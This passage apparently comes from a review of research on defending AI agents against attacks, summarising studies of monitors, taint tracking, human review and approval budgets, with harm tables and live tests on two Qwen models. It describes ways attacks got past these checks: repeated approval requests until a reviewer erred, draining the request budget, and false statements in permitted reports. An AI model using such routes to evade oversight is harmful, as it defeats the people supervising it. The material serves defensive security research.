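Removing a layer can also mislead about what it contributes. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) considers a layer that receives almost only attacks because earlier layers have filtered out the honest requests. Removing that layer lets many attacks through, which makes its judgement look valuable, but blocking every request would work about as well. The paper recommends also replacing the layer with a fixed answer to see whether its judgement adds anything.

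*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compares 14 combinations of defences on 13 tasks. It scores each run from 0 to 10 by the worst unauthorised action that went through. Writing a false file scores 3, and sending out confidential data scores 10.

When an attacker fully controlled the model, the average harm was 10.00 with no defence. A monitor that allowed only the actions each task required, and stopped confidential data from leaving, reduced it to 0.69. Adding taint tracking, which sent actions to a human reviewer if the agent had read untrusted text, reduced it to 0.26. But taint tracking and a reviewer without the monitor left the harm at 10.00, because the model could keep requesting approval until the reviewer made a mistake.

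The researchers then made the taint tracking miss some untrusted text and, separately, removed some of the monitor's rules at random:

| Share still working | Harm as taint tracking fails | Harm as rules go missing, monitor alone | Harm as rules go missing, monitor with taint tracking and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 0.34 | 1.62 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 3.21 | 2.17 |
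| 40% | 0.51 | 5.32 | 4.43 |
| 0% | 0.69 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

When taint tracking failed completely, harm rose only to the level seen with the monitor alone. Missing rules did much more damage, and review made up for only part of it. However, taint tracking in this study only determined when to call the reviewer, and the monitor's own rule on confidential data kept working. The figures therefore don't show what would happen in a system like FIDES, where the labels determine whether to block a call.

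The study also tested a budget for approval requests. Once the budget was used up, the monitor automatically refused further requests. Without the monitor's other rules, a budget of one request per run reduced the harm from 10.00 to 2.25, but it also reduced the share of honest tasks completed from 99.5% to 95.4%. An attacker could use up this budget too, by taking the one request that an honest action needed.

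These harm figures come from simulation. The monitors were real code, but the model's obedience, the reviewer's mistakes and the taint-tracking failures were assumed. The monitor's limit of 0.69 is the firmer result, because the simulation already assumes that the model obeys every attack. That limit still results partly from the simulation's setup, since the monitor permitted exactly the actions that the scoring counted as authorised. The benefit of human review depends on an assumed reviewer who initially catches 90% of bad requests and gets worse with fatigue.

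Aljumaily and colleagues also ran the monitor with two small live models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, in 156 attacked runs each. The 1.5B model attempted the attacker's action in 64% of runs and the 7B model in 84%, and the monitor let the action through in 1.3% and 7.7% of runs, respectively. Every successful attack involved a false statement in a report the agent was allowed to write. The live tests included neither taint tracking nor human review, and the attackers did not adapt to the defences. No part of the study included a spending limit, so it did not test the shop's combination of a budget and labels.
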